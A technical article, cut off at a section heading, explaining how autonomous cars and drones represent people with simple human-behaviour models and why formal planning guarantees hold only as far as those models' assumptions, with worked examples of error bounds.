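# Simple models of human behaviour in autonomous systems, and the planning guarantees that depend on them

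## How designers represent people in autonomous systems

In the engineering of robots, vehicles and cockpit automation, a human model is a mathematical rule that predicts a person's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from the situation. A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing needs such a rule because it can safely keep its speed only if the person at the kerb stays there. Automation that hands an aircraft back to its pilot also needs one, because the handover works only if the pilot responds in time. These rules are usually short. Some contain little more than a reaction time, and others little more than a single number for how reliably people pick the better of two options. The planning software then treats the model as a complete description of the person.

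Engineers worked this way long before there were self-driving cars. In the late 1970s, Johannsen and Rouse explained why in *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior*. An engineer who already has equations for the aircraft or the power plant wants equations for the operator too, so that one analysis can cover both. They defended this approach by arguing that people adapt to the machine they work with, so their actions become somewhat machine-like, and a good description of the task gives a reasonable first prediction of what the person will do. To test how much the equations covered, each of them wrote down everything he would do on an imagined drive from one man's house to the other's. The steering models of the time covered only a small part of what they listed. Much of the conscious activity was making plans and checking on them, and nobody had a model of planning that worked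 outside a particular setting.

### People beside the machine and people in charge of it

Designers account for people in two roles. Some people share a space with the machine, such as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in the next lane. They have their own goals and no obligation to the machine, and its sensors register them from the outside, mostly as a position and a speed. Other people operate or supervise the machine, such as pilots, drone operators and drivers of partly automated cars. The designer knows more about them because they have had some training, follow procedures and touch controls that the software can read. But a supervisor may do nothing visible for an hour, and then it matters a great deal whether they are still paying attention.

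One car can involve both roles at once. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis largely about driving, places people in the machine's environment, inside its control loop, or above it as supervisors. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a position paper by fifteen researchers in robotics and verification, divide the people who interact with a self-driving car into its driver or riders, the drivers of other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists. A person's role determines what the model has to predict: where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, or whether an operator will respond, how late, and whether correctly.

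The person's role does not determine how pessimistic the designer should be. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) surveys formal synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a precise statement of what it must do. It reports that many researchers treat people as a source of uncertainty or as changes in the environment to which the robot reacts. Others model the person as an adversary who does the worst possible thing, as a collaborator who shares the controls, or as an agent with uncertain behaviour. A few use no human model and rely on feedback from the person.

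### What goes into the rule and what stays out

A human model takes a situation x as input, such as the pedestrian's distance from the kerb and the car's distance and speed, and predicts an action u, such as stepping out or waiting. The model is either a function u = h(x; θ), which gives one action, or a set of probabilities P(u | x; θ). The parameters θ are the adjustable numbers in the model. A parametric model has a fixed form and a few parameters, which the designer adjusts to match recorded behaviour as closely as possible. Sometimes no parameter values match what people really do, a problem called *misspecification* that more data cannot fix.

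*Context* here means everything that affects behaviour but is missing from x, such as fatigue, local custom, or the other alarms and tasks that change how a pilot responds. Some of it is internal to the person. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) review models of pilots and other operators, and treat the human like any other engineered component, with inputs, outputs, faults and hidden states. Hidden states are internal conditions that nobody can observe directly. Those Wang and Pinto discuss include workload, situational awareness, vigilance, boredom, complacency and trust.

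Their account helps explain why a designer would leave out workload, situational awareness and trust. Workload has no accepted formal definition. Researchers generally describe it as a relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has, and they measure it by performance, by the person's own rating, or by signals such as heart rate and brain activity. These measures often give conflicting results. Both high and low workload degrade performance, the latter perhaps through boredom. Situational awareness roughly means knowing what is going on around you and which parts of it matter, but operators with excellent awareness sometimes make poor decisions. Trust can fall after a temporary fault that did no lasting harm. Some critics dismiss these as "folk" concepts with common-sense appeal and little science behind them, while defenders point to a large body of experiments.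 Wang and Pinto take the practical view that the concepts have produced useful engineering models, whatever their scientific standing.

Leaving a hidden state out has a definite mathematical effect. Let z be the hidden state, attentive or distracted. What a designer can observe is the average

P(u | x) = Σ P(u | x, z) · P(z | x), with the sum running over the values of z.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attentive operator answers a prompt in time with probability 0.98 and a distracted one with probability 0.60. If operators were attentive 80% of the time when the designer collected the data, the model without z will put the probability of a timely answer at 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.904. If the same operators move to a duller shift on which they are attentive half the time, the true probability drops to 0.79, even though they behave as before in each state. The model will still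 predict 0.904 because it has no input that reflects how often operators are attentive.

### Three simple forms

The plainest human model is a fixed reaction time followed by a fixed response. If a signal comes at time s, the person carries on as before until s + τ and from then on does one prescribed thing:

u(t) = u₀ for t < s + τ, and u(t) = u₁ for t ≥ s + τ.

For a driver who must brake, u₀ is holding the speed v and u₁ is slowing at a constant rate a. With a reaction time τ, the car covers vτ + v²/(2a) before it stops, so the stopping distance at a given speed depends on only two parameters, τ and a. At 10 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops in 20 metres if the reaction time is one second and in 30 metres if it is two. Models of human control have long included such delays. The optimal control model, which Johannsen and Rouse count among the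 most popular models of manual steering and flying, contains a time delay, a muscle lag and two sources of noise.

Sadigh's controller for cars that share control with a driver is a modern use of the same idea. The software predicts when it may soon be unable to meet its requirements and asks the driver to take over at least one reaction time, τ, beforehand. The controller monitors nothing else about the driver. A cautious designer can choose a large τ, but no finite value describes a driver who has fallen asleep, or one who wakes and turns the wheel the wrong way.

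People who share a space with the machine have choices, and for choices the usual form is the *noisy-rational model*. In it, actions of higher value to the person are exponentially more likely:

P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′)), with the sum running over all available actions u′.

Q(x, u) is the value to the person of taking action u in situation x, including its consequences. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. If waiting is worth 2 units more to a pedestrian than stepping out in front of the car, the probability of stepping out is 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is 12% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 2. With only two actions, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person has strong preferences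 and a low β or weak preferences and a high β.

To get these values, Sadigh writes the human's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of features that an engineer picks by hand, such as the distance to the edge of the road, and then finds the weights that make recorded driving most probable. This procedure is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In her model, the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. The formula has no separate β because scaling all the weights has the same effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), which concerns software partners for people in a cooking task, uses the noisy-rational rule as part of a larger model, with parameters for how often the simulated human stands idle, pauses to think after a subtask or acts at random.

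For operators the natural addition is memory of a crude sort. A *Markov chain of operator states* lists a few conditions and gives the probability of passing from each to each in one time step:

P(z at step t + 1 is j | z at step t is i) = T(i, j).

Each condition then has its own action probabilities. Suppose an attentive operator becomes distracted with probability 0.05 in any minute, and a distracted one recovers with probability 0.20. In the long run the operator is distracted 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the time, and a spell of distraction lasts five minutes on average. The chain therefore includes a simple version of the hidden state that the other two forms omit, and it produces the 80-to-20 mixture of the earlier example. Its weakness is the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, so an operator who has been distracted for twenty minutes is exactly as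 likely to recover in the next minute as one who has just become distracted. Wang and Pinto mention a variant for supervisors of unmanned vehicles, the hidden semi-Markov model, which is meant to capture the timing of such changes.

Pedestrian models often combine these elements. *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks* (2020) gives the pedestrian four states (approaching, waiting, crossing, walking away) and uses only position and velocity as input. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) uses the same four states, and its pedestrian keeps a constant velocity within each, apart from random noise. The pedestrian decides whether to cross by *gap acceptance*, which means looking at the gap between cars and accepting or rejecting it. For simplicity, the first paper assumes that someone who reaches the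 kerb in the middle of a gap always waits for the next one, although real pedestrians sometimes don't.

*Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) reports that many models simplify further, giving a yielding pedestrian only two speeds, stopped and walking. It proposes learning from data how people adjust their pace. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) presents a richer model, in which a pedestrian sees the approaching car imperfectly and makes nearly the best decisions that this limited vision allows. The modellers had to run a learning algorithm inside a simulated road to produce that behaviour, whereas the reaction-time model needs one line of arithmetic.

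### Four planning terms at a pedestrian crossing

To use a model of human behaviour, a machine needs it as part of a planning problem, usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes an MDP for a car at a crossing without signals, following an earlier method by Thornton. The state includes the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, whether the pedestrian is in the crossing, the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped) and the car's previous acceleration command. The action is the next acceleration. The reward is a sum of terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness, and the solution is a policy, a table or function that gives an action for every state. Strictly, this is a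 *partially observable* MDP, in which the machine cannot see the whole state and has to work with probabilities for the rest.

The transition probabilities include the model of human behaviour. The car's motion follows elementary mechanics, and the probability that the pedestrian enters or leaves the crossing comes from recorded data. When the 2019 paper ran Thornton's method for comparison with its own, it fixed the pedestrian's posture, the only variable that hinted at their attention, at "stopped" throughout.

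A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad event, for example Pr(collision) ≤ 0.001 for each approach to the crossing. In the earlier example, waiting is worth 2 units more to the pedestrian than stepping out. If the car is going too fast to stop should the pedestrian step out, the collision probability with β = 2 is 1.8%, so the car must slow down. With β = 3.5 it is about 0.09%, so the car may keep its speed, even though the road, the brakes and the pedestrian's preferences are the same.

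A *planning guarantee* is a proved statement about the result of a plan, true whenever its stated assumptions hold. For the car it might read: if pedestrians here choose by the noisy-rational rule with these values and β of at least 3.5, the collision probability at this speed is at most one in a thousand. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, divide such a claim into two. An *abstract guarantee* holds for a model and for the data behind it. An *operational guarantee* holds for the real system in its real surroundings, and they list human behaviour among those surroundings. Assumptions connect them:

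abstract guarantee and assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to trust the car at the crossing.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the behaviour a system encounters in use and the behaviour in the data used to build or calibrate its model. Suppose engineers estimated β from office workers at midday, and the car now reaches the same crossing as a school lets out. Li and colleagues use the absence of such a shift as their leading example of an assumption. Someone could test this assumption and find it false, and it concerns all the parts of the problem together because it compares what the running system observes with the data the designers had.

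### Why designers want few parameters

The most obvious reason to use a simple model of people is that data are scarce. Recordings of people responding to a particular machine are expensive, and none exist before the machine does. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to measure how much a structured model reduces the data needed. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The car does best if it merges in front of a human driver who will make room. One version of the robot assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of five features, including distance to other cars and forward progress, and learned only the weights. Another made no assumption about what drivers want and used a neural network with three layers of 128 units, which has more than 32,000 connection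 weights between those layers alone.

The robot with the structured model merged in front from the start, because a model in which drivers avoid collisions already implies that they will slow down for a car that cuts in. The network needed about ten times as much data to do as well, and even then only when the experimenters gave it examples of the ideal manoeuvre. When the robot with the network gathered its own data, it let the human pass, so it never collected the examples it needed to learn to merge. However, the simulated driver in this part of the test behaved exactly as the structured model assumes, which no real driver does. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would on average outperform the structured model given enough of the right data. The structured model needs less data because its form determines its predictions in situations the recordings do not cover, but those predictions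 will be wrong where the form is wrong.

Designers also use simple models of people because the planner has to compute quickly. A car's planner typically works out a sequence of actions for the next few moments, carries out the first, and starts again. For every candidate plan, it has to use the human model to predict what the person would do. Because the person and the car respond to each other, an accurate model would be a game in which each side reasons about the other. Sadigh judged that game intractable, and also doubted that people play such games as theory prescribes. Her simplification assumes that the person sees the car's plan and makes the best response to it, which lets the planner run in close to real time. Swamy and colleagues use the same simplification, but concede that it amounts to assuming the driver can read the robot's mind.

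Models that need less computation leave out more of human behaviour. Sadigh lists three that were in common use for other drivers: they stay within a bounded disturbance, they hold their present velocity, or they roughly follow one of a set of known trajectories. In all three, the other driver does not react to the autonomous car. A planner that relies on these models can only keep the car out of the way. It cannot predict that a driver will yield, so the car waits to change lanes until everyone has passed.

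A human model in the form of a Markov chain combines readily with an MDP for the machine. Each state of the combined model pairs a condition of the operator with a state of the machine, and a standard algorithm computes the controller. Wang and Pinto describe a project that did this for a drone and its operator. However, combining the models multiplies the number of states, so a drone model with 10,000 states and an operator who is either attentive or distracted produce 20,000 pairs. Adding five levels each of workload, trust and vigilance raises the total to 2.5 million. This growth affects many verification methods and pushes designers towards operator models with very few conditions. Cognitive models, which represent how a person perceives and reasons, can show why an error happens, but they are harder to use in a proof. Of the twelve entries in Wang and Pinto's table of formal human models,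 only one can be used to calculate how likely an event is.

Finally, simple models are easier for certifiers to check. They can compare a reaction time of 1.5 seconds with published experiments and object that tired drivers are slower. The reference drivers that some regulators use for automated vehicles lend themselves to this kind of check. Certifiers cannot assess a neural network's 32,000 connection weights this way, and Wang and Pinto regard the use of black-box networks to verify human performance as an open question. They also ask for tools whose results can be interpreted by human-factors specialists, who would be the ones to notice a wrong assumption. But a number that is easy to interpret may still be the wrong one to use. A single reaction time leaves out the variation between people, and the slowest drivers matter more in an assessment than the average. Overall, Wang and Pinto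 find that stochastic models of operators are easier to construct than detailed cognitive models but generalise poorly to other tasks and contexts.

A designer still has to decide how simple a model can be. Markkula (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, proposes starting from the interaction rather than the person. The modeller should focus on the aspects of behaviour to which safety, performance and human satisfaction are most sensitive, and can leave out the rest. For the car at the crossing, that would favour modelling when a pedestrian steps out over their exact walking speed on the pavement. The advice seems sound, but it presupposes that the modeller can tell in advance which aspects those are, so Markkula offers a way to form hypotheses about them from existing interactions between humans.

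### Why a guarantee needs stated assumptions about people

Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that no one can verify a complete human-robot system, because physical systems are uncertain, people differ, and the two affect each other. Any proof therefore concerns a formal model, and to write one the engineer must state its assumptions about the human, the robot and the surroundings. The researchers see this requirement as useful because explicit assumptions show when the guarantee stops holding and let a designer plan for that case, so that the system degrades gradually instead of failing outright.

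Kress-Gazit and colleagues have in mind *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which an engineer proves that a system behaves correctly provided that its input meets a precise description. In human-robot interaction, the human supplies the input. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about people, for instance that nobody enters a crossing faster than a stated speed, just as it depends on the strength of the brakes. A useful assumption about people must support verification, keep the computation manageable and capture what is peculiar to humans. Kress-Gazit and colleagues present meeting all three requirements at once as an unsolved problem. More exhaustive methods can handle only coarser models. Synthesis, which builds a controller together with its guarantee, needs the coarsest model of all. Testing can use far more realistic models of people but proves nothing about untried cases.

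Assumptions about people are hard to write because people change over time and differ from one another. Operators who grow used to a machine become less careful, cut corners and pass closer to obstacles, so a description that was true in the first week may be false by the third month. Fatigue changes behaviour between morning and evening, and illness or recovery changes it over months. Every robot of a given type can share one model, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues hold that there is no model of a "typical" human, and that even finding the right family of parameters to describe how people vary seems nearly impossible.

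A simple model of people is adequate for some tasks. Some driver-assistance systems track the driver's eyes and suggest a break if they stop moving. The model behind this is very simple, but it applies to almost everyone, and the system only has to detect that something is wrong, not predict what the driver will do next. A collision guarantee depends much more on its pedestrian model, because the stated probability is only as accurate as the model's prediction of what the pedestrian will do.

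The wider literature on guarantees rarely includes explicit assumptions about people. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on the control, verification and monitoring of machines run by software. More than half of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model of the system, while human behaviour was among the categories that each made up less than 6%. Their sample excluded research on interaction with humans, so the figure does not describe specialists in that field, but it suggests that other engineers seldom write down what they expect of the people around their machines. This matters for *runtime monitoring*, in which software checks during operation whether the system and its surroundings still match their description. A monitor can switch a car to a safe mode when a pedestrian breaks an assumption, but only if the designers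 have stated that assumption.

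## From a human model to a planning guarantee

Following one proof from beginning to end helps show which assumptions about people a guarantee depends on. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes verification, which checks a finished control strategy, from synthesis, which either finds a strategy that meets the requirement or shows that none exists. The example here is a synthesis problem involving a human operator, from *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015). The same four researchers published a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016).

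### Building the guarantee for a surveillance drone

A drone must photograph six waypoints on a road network. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. The drone mostly flies itself. A human operator steers the camera and decides whether the picture is good enough or the drone must loiter and try again. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

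The model of the machine, a drone, has 63 states. The drone can be at one of the six waypoints (6 states), at one of eight angles of approach around each waypoint (48 states), or at one of nine points along the roads (9 states). In many of these states the drone has several possible moves, and synthesis determines which one it takes.

The model treats the operator as a Markov chain. For each camera task, workload is low or high with probability 0.5. In the baseline, the picture is good with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. Once the operator has done a set number of tasks, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.7, they fall to 0.63 and 0.56. A bad picture always leads to another loiter. At a checkpoint, the operator picks each road with a fixed probability.

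Feng and colleagues took the general shape of this model from research on human performance. One study they cite found that people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial rate. But they call the model's specific numbers "fictional", because they had no data from real operators. Their results therefore show how to build such a guarantee, but provide little evidence of how well people fly drones.

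*Combine the two.* Let s be the joint state of drone and operator, a the drone's action and u the operator's. The probability of the next state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(u | s) · P(s′ | s, a, u), with the sum running over the operator's actions u.

The proof uses the human model only here, as the factor P(u | s). The combined model is a Markov decision process with about 60,000 states. That is small for PRISM, the model-checking program Feng and colleagues used, which can handle up to 10¹⁰ states.

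A planning guarantee needs a stated requirement. This might be a limit on the expected time to photograph all the waypoints, on the expected number of visits to restricted zones, or on both. For a car, it would more often be a chance constraint on collisions.

*Compute a policy.* For a single cost, such as time, the best achievable expected cost V(s) from each state satisfies

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

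where c(s, a) is the cost of the current step and V is zero once the mission is complete. A computer can start from a guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The minimising action in each state is the policy. To bound the probability of a collision within T steps, the program works backwards in the same way: it gives collision states the value 1 and, with no steps left, all others the value 0, then averages over next states T times.

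The guaranteed number is the value at the starting state. For a mission covering three of the waypoints, with the baseline accuracies, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 units. The operator chooses a point on the trade-off curve between these extremes, where neither figure can improve without worsening the other. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) adapts the same drone problem to the case in which the planner knows only a range for how heavily the operator weighs time against risk.

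The policy can depend heavily on the operator. Feng and colleagues computed the plan that used the least fuel for two imagined operators, each of whom always makes the same choice at a given checkpoint. For a cautious operator who avoids restricted zones, the best plan visited the sixth waypoint, turned back through the start and then went to the second, using 8 units of fuel. For an operator who tends to enter the zones, the best plan went to the second waypoint first and let the operator send the drone through a zone to the sixth, using 5 units. The second plan saves fuel only if the operator does send the drone through the zone.

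Varying the operator's road choices changed the trade-off curve most, and did so irregularly. Accuracy had a smaller effect, and fatigue had the smallest. The time each action takes in the model helps explain this order. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, repeated loitering adds on average less than 2 time units per waypoint, whereas every extra stretch of road adds 60. A designer who can fund only one study of real operators would learn most from recording which roads they choose.

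### Letting the operator do anything

If nobody knows the probabilities of the operator's choices, the planner can look for a policy that works whatever the operator chooses. This makes the problem a two-player game between drone and operator. Feng and colleagues used the game for cases in which the designer cannot, or does not want to, restrict the operator's choices, for example because an emergency may require a change of route. They did not assume that operators are hostile.

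On its own, the game allows an operator to send the drone round the same three checkpoints forever, so that it never finishes its mission. To exclude this, the researchers added a *delegation probability*, the probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. A designer can estimate it from training records by counting how often operators delegate, and it does not depend on a particular map. The more the operator delegates, the shorter the guaranteed mission time. With no delegation, the guarantee was around 3,500 time units, while the fastest plan in the Markov decision process took about 400. The difference comes from dropping one assumption about the operator. The game keeps other assumptions, including the invented probabilities for the quality of the pictures.

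Feng and colleagues also describe models between the Markov decision process, which fixes the operator's choice probabilities, and the unrestricted game, which allows every possible distribution. They define an *admissible operating region* as the set of choice probabilities that the operator may follow. A larger region makes the guarantee weaker but harder to invalidate. They suggest finding the corner of the region that harms the mission most, then collecting data on whether real operators ever behave that way. Planning with an interval for each probability uses a similar idea.

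### What the proof assumes about the operator

The calculation uses P(u | s) as if it were a fact, which takes four assumptions.

The guarantee assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If the operator picks the risky road 30% of the time but the model's probability is 10%, every value computed from that checkpoint is wrong, and so are the values of all the states that lead to it.

**The state contains everything relevant.** In the equation for V, the future depends only on s. Feng and colleagues' model draws the operator's workload afresh for each task, so the probability of three bad pictures in a row, before fatigue sets in, is 0.15³, or 0.34%. If workload instead stayed low or high through all three tasks, the probability would be (0.1³ + 0.2³)/2 = 0.45%. That is about a third higher, although the chance of a bad picture on any single task is the same.

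Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, tested 105 people on a simplified version of the drone task. Participants decided how many times a simulated drone should circle each of ten road junctions. Each round could improve the picture but carried a 2% risk of a crash, and participants earned money for good pictures and for an intact drone. Of the 103 whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only five followed the benchmark for a rational player throughout. Participants who saw the result of every round reached the recommended stopping point after an unbroken run of gains in 84 cases, and kept circling in 70 of them. Protte and colleagues attribute this to the "hot hand" fallacy, the belief that a lucky streak will continue.

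The experiment is good evidence against models in which operators optimise, but weaker evidence that past luck changes behaviour. At junctions without a lucky streak, participants flew too long only 47% of the time, but those junctions include cases where participants stopped before reaching the recommended point. Some of those early stops may have been sensible, because the benchmark ignores the earnings from later junctions that a crash would forfeit. A handful of participants did write in a questionnaire that they kept flying as long as the gains continued. A model of those people must include the recent run of results in its state.

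**Behaviour stays constant.** The program uses the same table P(u | s) at every step and on every mission. The drone model counts tasks so that fatigue can change behaviour, but the fatigue rule never changes. An operator who improves with practice, or who flies a night shift for the first time, needs a different table.

**The person does not adapt to the policy.** While the program searches for the best policy, it changes a and keeps P(u | s) fixed. Feng and colleagues state that the drone's strategy should not influence the operator's choices. Their operator can respond to the drone's position, because it is part of the state. But the model cannot represent an operator who notices after a month that the drone always heads for one checkpoint and starts choosing differently there.

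### How a small error grows

None of these assumptions will hold exactly, so a designer needs to know how much a small error costs. The usual measure is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over all events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

If a person has only two possible actions, the total variation is the difference between the model's probability for one of them and the true probability. In the earlier example of operators on a dull shift, the model gave a timely answer a probability of 0.904 and the true probability was 0.79, so the total variation was 0.114.

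Suppose that, for a given policy and whatever has happened so far, the total variation distance d(P, Q) between the true distribution of the next state, P, and the modelled one, Q, is at most e. The proof is short if we track the overlap between the two distributions rather than their difference. Lobel and Parr (2024) do this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for the state reached after a number of steps, and the method works equally well for whole runs. The overlap of P and Q is the sum over all outcomes x of min(P(x), Q(x)), which equals 1 − d(P, Q), so the overlap for a single step is at least 1 − e.

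The probability of a whole run of T steps is a product of T one-step probabilities, both in the world and in the model. The smaller of the two products is at least as large as the product of the smaller factors. Summing over the possible last states leaves a factor of at least 1 − e, summing over the states before them leaves another, and so on back to the start. The overlap between true and modelled runs is then at least (1 − e)^T, which gives, for any event A that a run of T steps decides,

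| P(A) − Q(A) | ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ Te.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound for Markov chains under a more general notion of similar states, and explains how to extend it to decision processes.

Let e = 0.001 and T = 100, as in ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. Then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.095. If the planner has certified a collision probability of 1%, the real probability may be as high as 1% + 9.5% = 10.5%. The simpler bound Te gives 11%. In the worst case, an error of 0.001 per step makes the certified figure about ten times too low. With the dull-shift operator's error of 0.114, the bound reaches 70% after ten prompts, which makes the model's figure nearly useless.

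An error of this size is also hard to notice. Bian and Abate show that if an observer sees one run and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation between the runs. In the example this is at most 54.8%, barely better than chance. A tester would need to compare many runs with the model to detect the difference.

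Errors in accumulated quantities, such as mission time or fuel, can grow faster than errors in the probability of one event. If each step adds between 0 and 1 to the total, the error at step t is at most te, and the total error over T steps is at most eT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers methods that learn a model and plan with it, says that some researchers simulate fewer than about ten steps ahead in a learned model because of this kind of growth. A designer who certifies a whole journey can't shorten T in this way, because T is the length of the period that the guarantee covers, even if the car replans at every step.

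### When the bound is too pessimistic

No smaller bound holds in general. Bian and Abate give an example that reaches this one exactly. In one model the bad event never happens, and in the other it happens with probability e at every step and cannot be undone. A similar case is a pedestrian who is slightly more likely than modelled to step out at each moment in front of a car that can no longer stop.

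Most real errors do less damage than the bound allows. The model may be wrong about things that do not affect the event, such as how fast a pedestrian walks once safely across. It may overestimate the danger in some situations and underestimate it in others, so that the errors partly cancel. The largest errors may occur in states that the car seldom enters, while the bound assumes the worst error at every step. A mistake may also have no lasting effect, as when a car brakes for someone who stays on the kerb, then drives on as before. Bian and Abate apply their result to a simple weather model and ask for the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The theoretical bound on the error was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004.

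For long periods, the simpler form Te is pessimistic for a different reason. With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, it equals 1 and so guarantees nothing, whereas 1 − (1 − e)^T is 63%. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to a proof that adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, even once the total exceeds 1. Their version removes this double counting, but a 63% margin is still useless for certifying a car.

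### How the planner exploits errors in the model

So far the policy has been fixed. In practice, a planner compares many policies and keeps the one with the best predicted result, which makes model errors more harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty plans all have a true collision probability of 1%, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and that estimate averages about 0.44%. The certificate therefore understates the plan's true 1% risk by more than half.

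When a car interacts with another driver, an error in its human model is dangerous if it makes the driver seem more likely to yield than they are. Suppose the car can either wait for a gap or cut in ahead of a driver who will probably yield, and the two will collide if the driver doesn't. The limit on collision probability is 0.1%. If the model predicts that drivers yield 99.95% of the time, the planner calculates a 0.05% risk and allows the car to cut in. If drivers really yield only 97% of the time, the actual risk is 3%. If instead the model predicts 97% and the true figure is 99.95%, the planner rejects the manoeuvre and the car loses a few seconds waiting. In Swamy and colleagues' simulation, the robot car that merged in front also relied on its model of the other driver, who did yield.

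Lobel and Parr bound the harm by splitting it into two parts. The model may underrate the best plan, and it may overrate the plan the planner chooses. If the error for any single plan is at most Δ, the chosen plan is at most 2Δ worse than the best one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the same factor of two for a program that picks from a list of simulated candidates. In the example with e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the chosen plan's collision probability could therefore be up to 19 percentage points higher than that of the safest available plan.

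The growth bound covers the chosen plan as well as any other, provided that e is a true maximum over all the situations the plan can reach. Designers rarely have such a maximum. They can measure only an average error on recorded behaviour, and the recordings come from people interacting with an earlier machine or with none. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the bound for this case, with one term for the model's average error on the recorded data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data. An optimised plan tends to make the second term large. For example, if the recordings contain few cars that cut in sharply, the model's prediction of how people react to that manoeuvre is mostly extrapolation, and a planner looking for quick routes will propose it whenever the extrapolation is favourable.

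If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner can't exploit the error, because the ranking is still right and only the certified number is wrong. The dangerous plans are those whose predicted advantage comes from what a person will do, such as the drone's 5-unit route through the restricted zone.

### What a designer can claim

In all these cases the theorem is still valid, but its assumption that people behave as modelled is false, so it no longer bounds the real probability of collision. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the most significant barrier to certifying a system is ensuring that assumptions from earlier stages of engineering agree with the formal model.

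A designer can therefore honestly claim a conditional guarantee that states the human model as an assumption. Feng and colleagues point out that synthesis can work directly from such an assume-guarantee requirement. The designer can also add a margin for error in the model. If the collision probability over T steps is p under the model, and the true and modelled behaviour differ by at most e per step in every situation the policy can reach, then the true collision probability is at most p + 1 − (1 − e)^T.

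The designer can also use that formula to work out how accurate the human model has to be. To promise 1% over 100 steps when the model's own figure is 0.5%, e must be no more than about 0.00005. Hardly any model of human behaviour comes with evidence that it is that accurate. Without such evidence, the designer can change the human model by a known amount and compute the result again, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) does for a simulated drone mission with 15,625 states. This test can reveal that a plan's safety depends on a single choice by the operator, so that the designer can study that choice or rule the plan out, but it does not replace the missing evidence about people.

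## Wrong assumptions about people's goals, and checks on the model's fit

Even if a designer cannot prove that a human model is accurate, the machine can check while it runs whether the people around it behave as the model predicts. This check is most useful when the model assumes the wrong goal for a person, because the planner then relies on precise but mistaken predictions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed one such check between 2018 and 2021, and their papers also describe its limits.

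### A spill the robot cannot see

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, considered a small quadcopter crossing a room in which a person is walking. Their human model is the noisy-rational one. It assumes that the person wants to reach a known spot g by the shortest route, so the value of a step u from position x is

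Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖,

which is the length of the step plus the distance still to go, with a minus sign. Suppose that g is 4 metres straight ahead and that steps are one metre long. A step straight ahead then has a value of −4, and a step at 45 degrees to one side has a value of about −4.37. At β = 10, the sideways step is only 2.5% as likely as the straight one. At β = 0.05, it is 98% as likely, and the model predicts hardly anything.

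If there is a coffee spill on the floor between the person and the goal, the person sees it and walks around it, but the robot's model contains no spill. With β = 10, the robot predicts that the person will carry straight on, and it may plan to fly through the space the person is about to turn into. A lower β makes the prediction vaguer, but no value of β makes the detour the most likely path, because the formula never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one. This is a case of misspecification, which also occurs when a robot has a list of places people usually walk to and someone heads for a place that is not on it.

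### Reading β as model confidence

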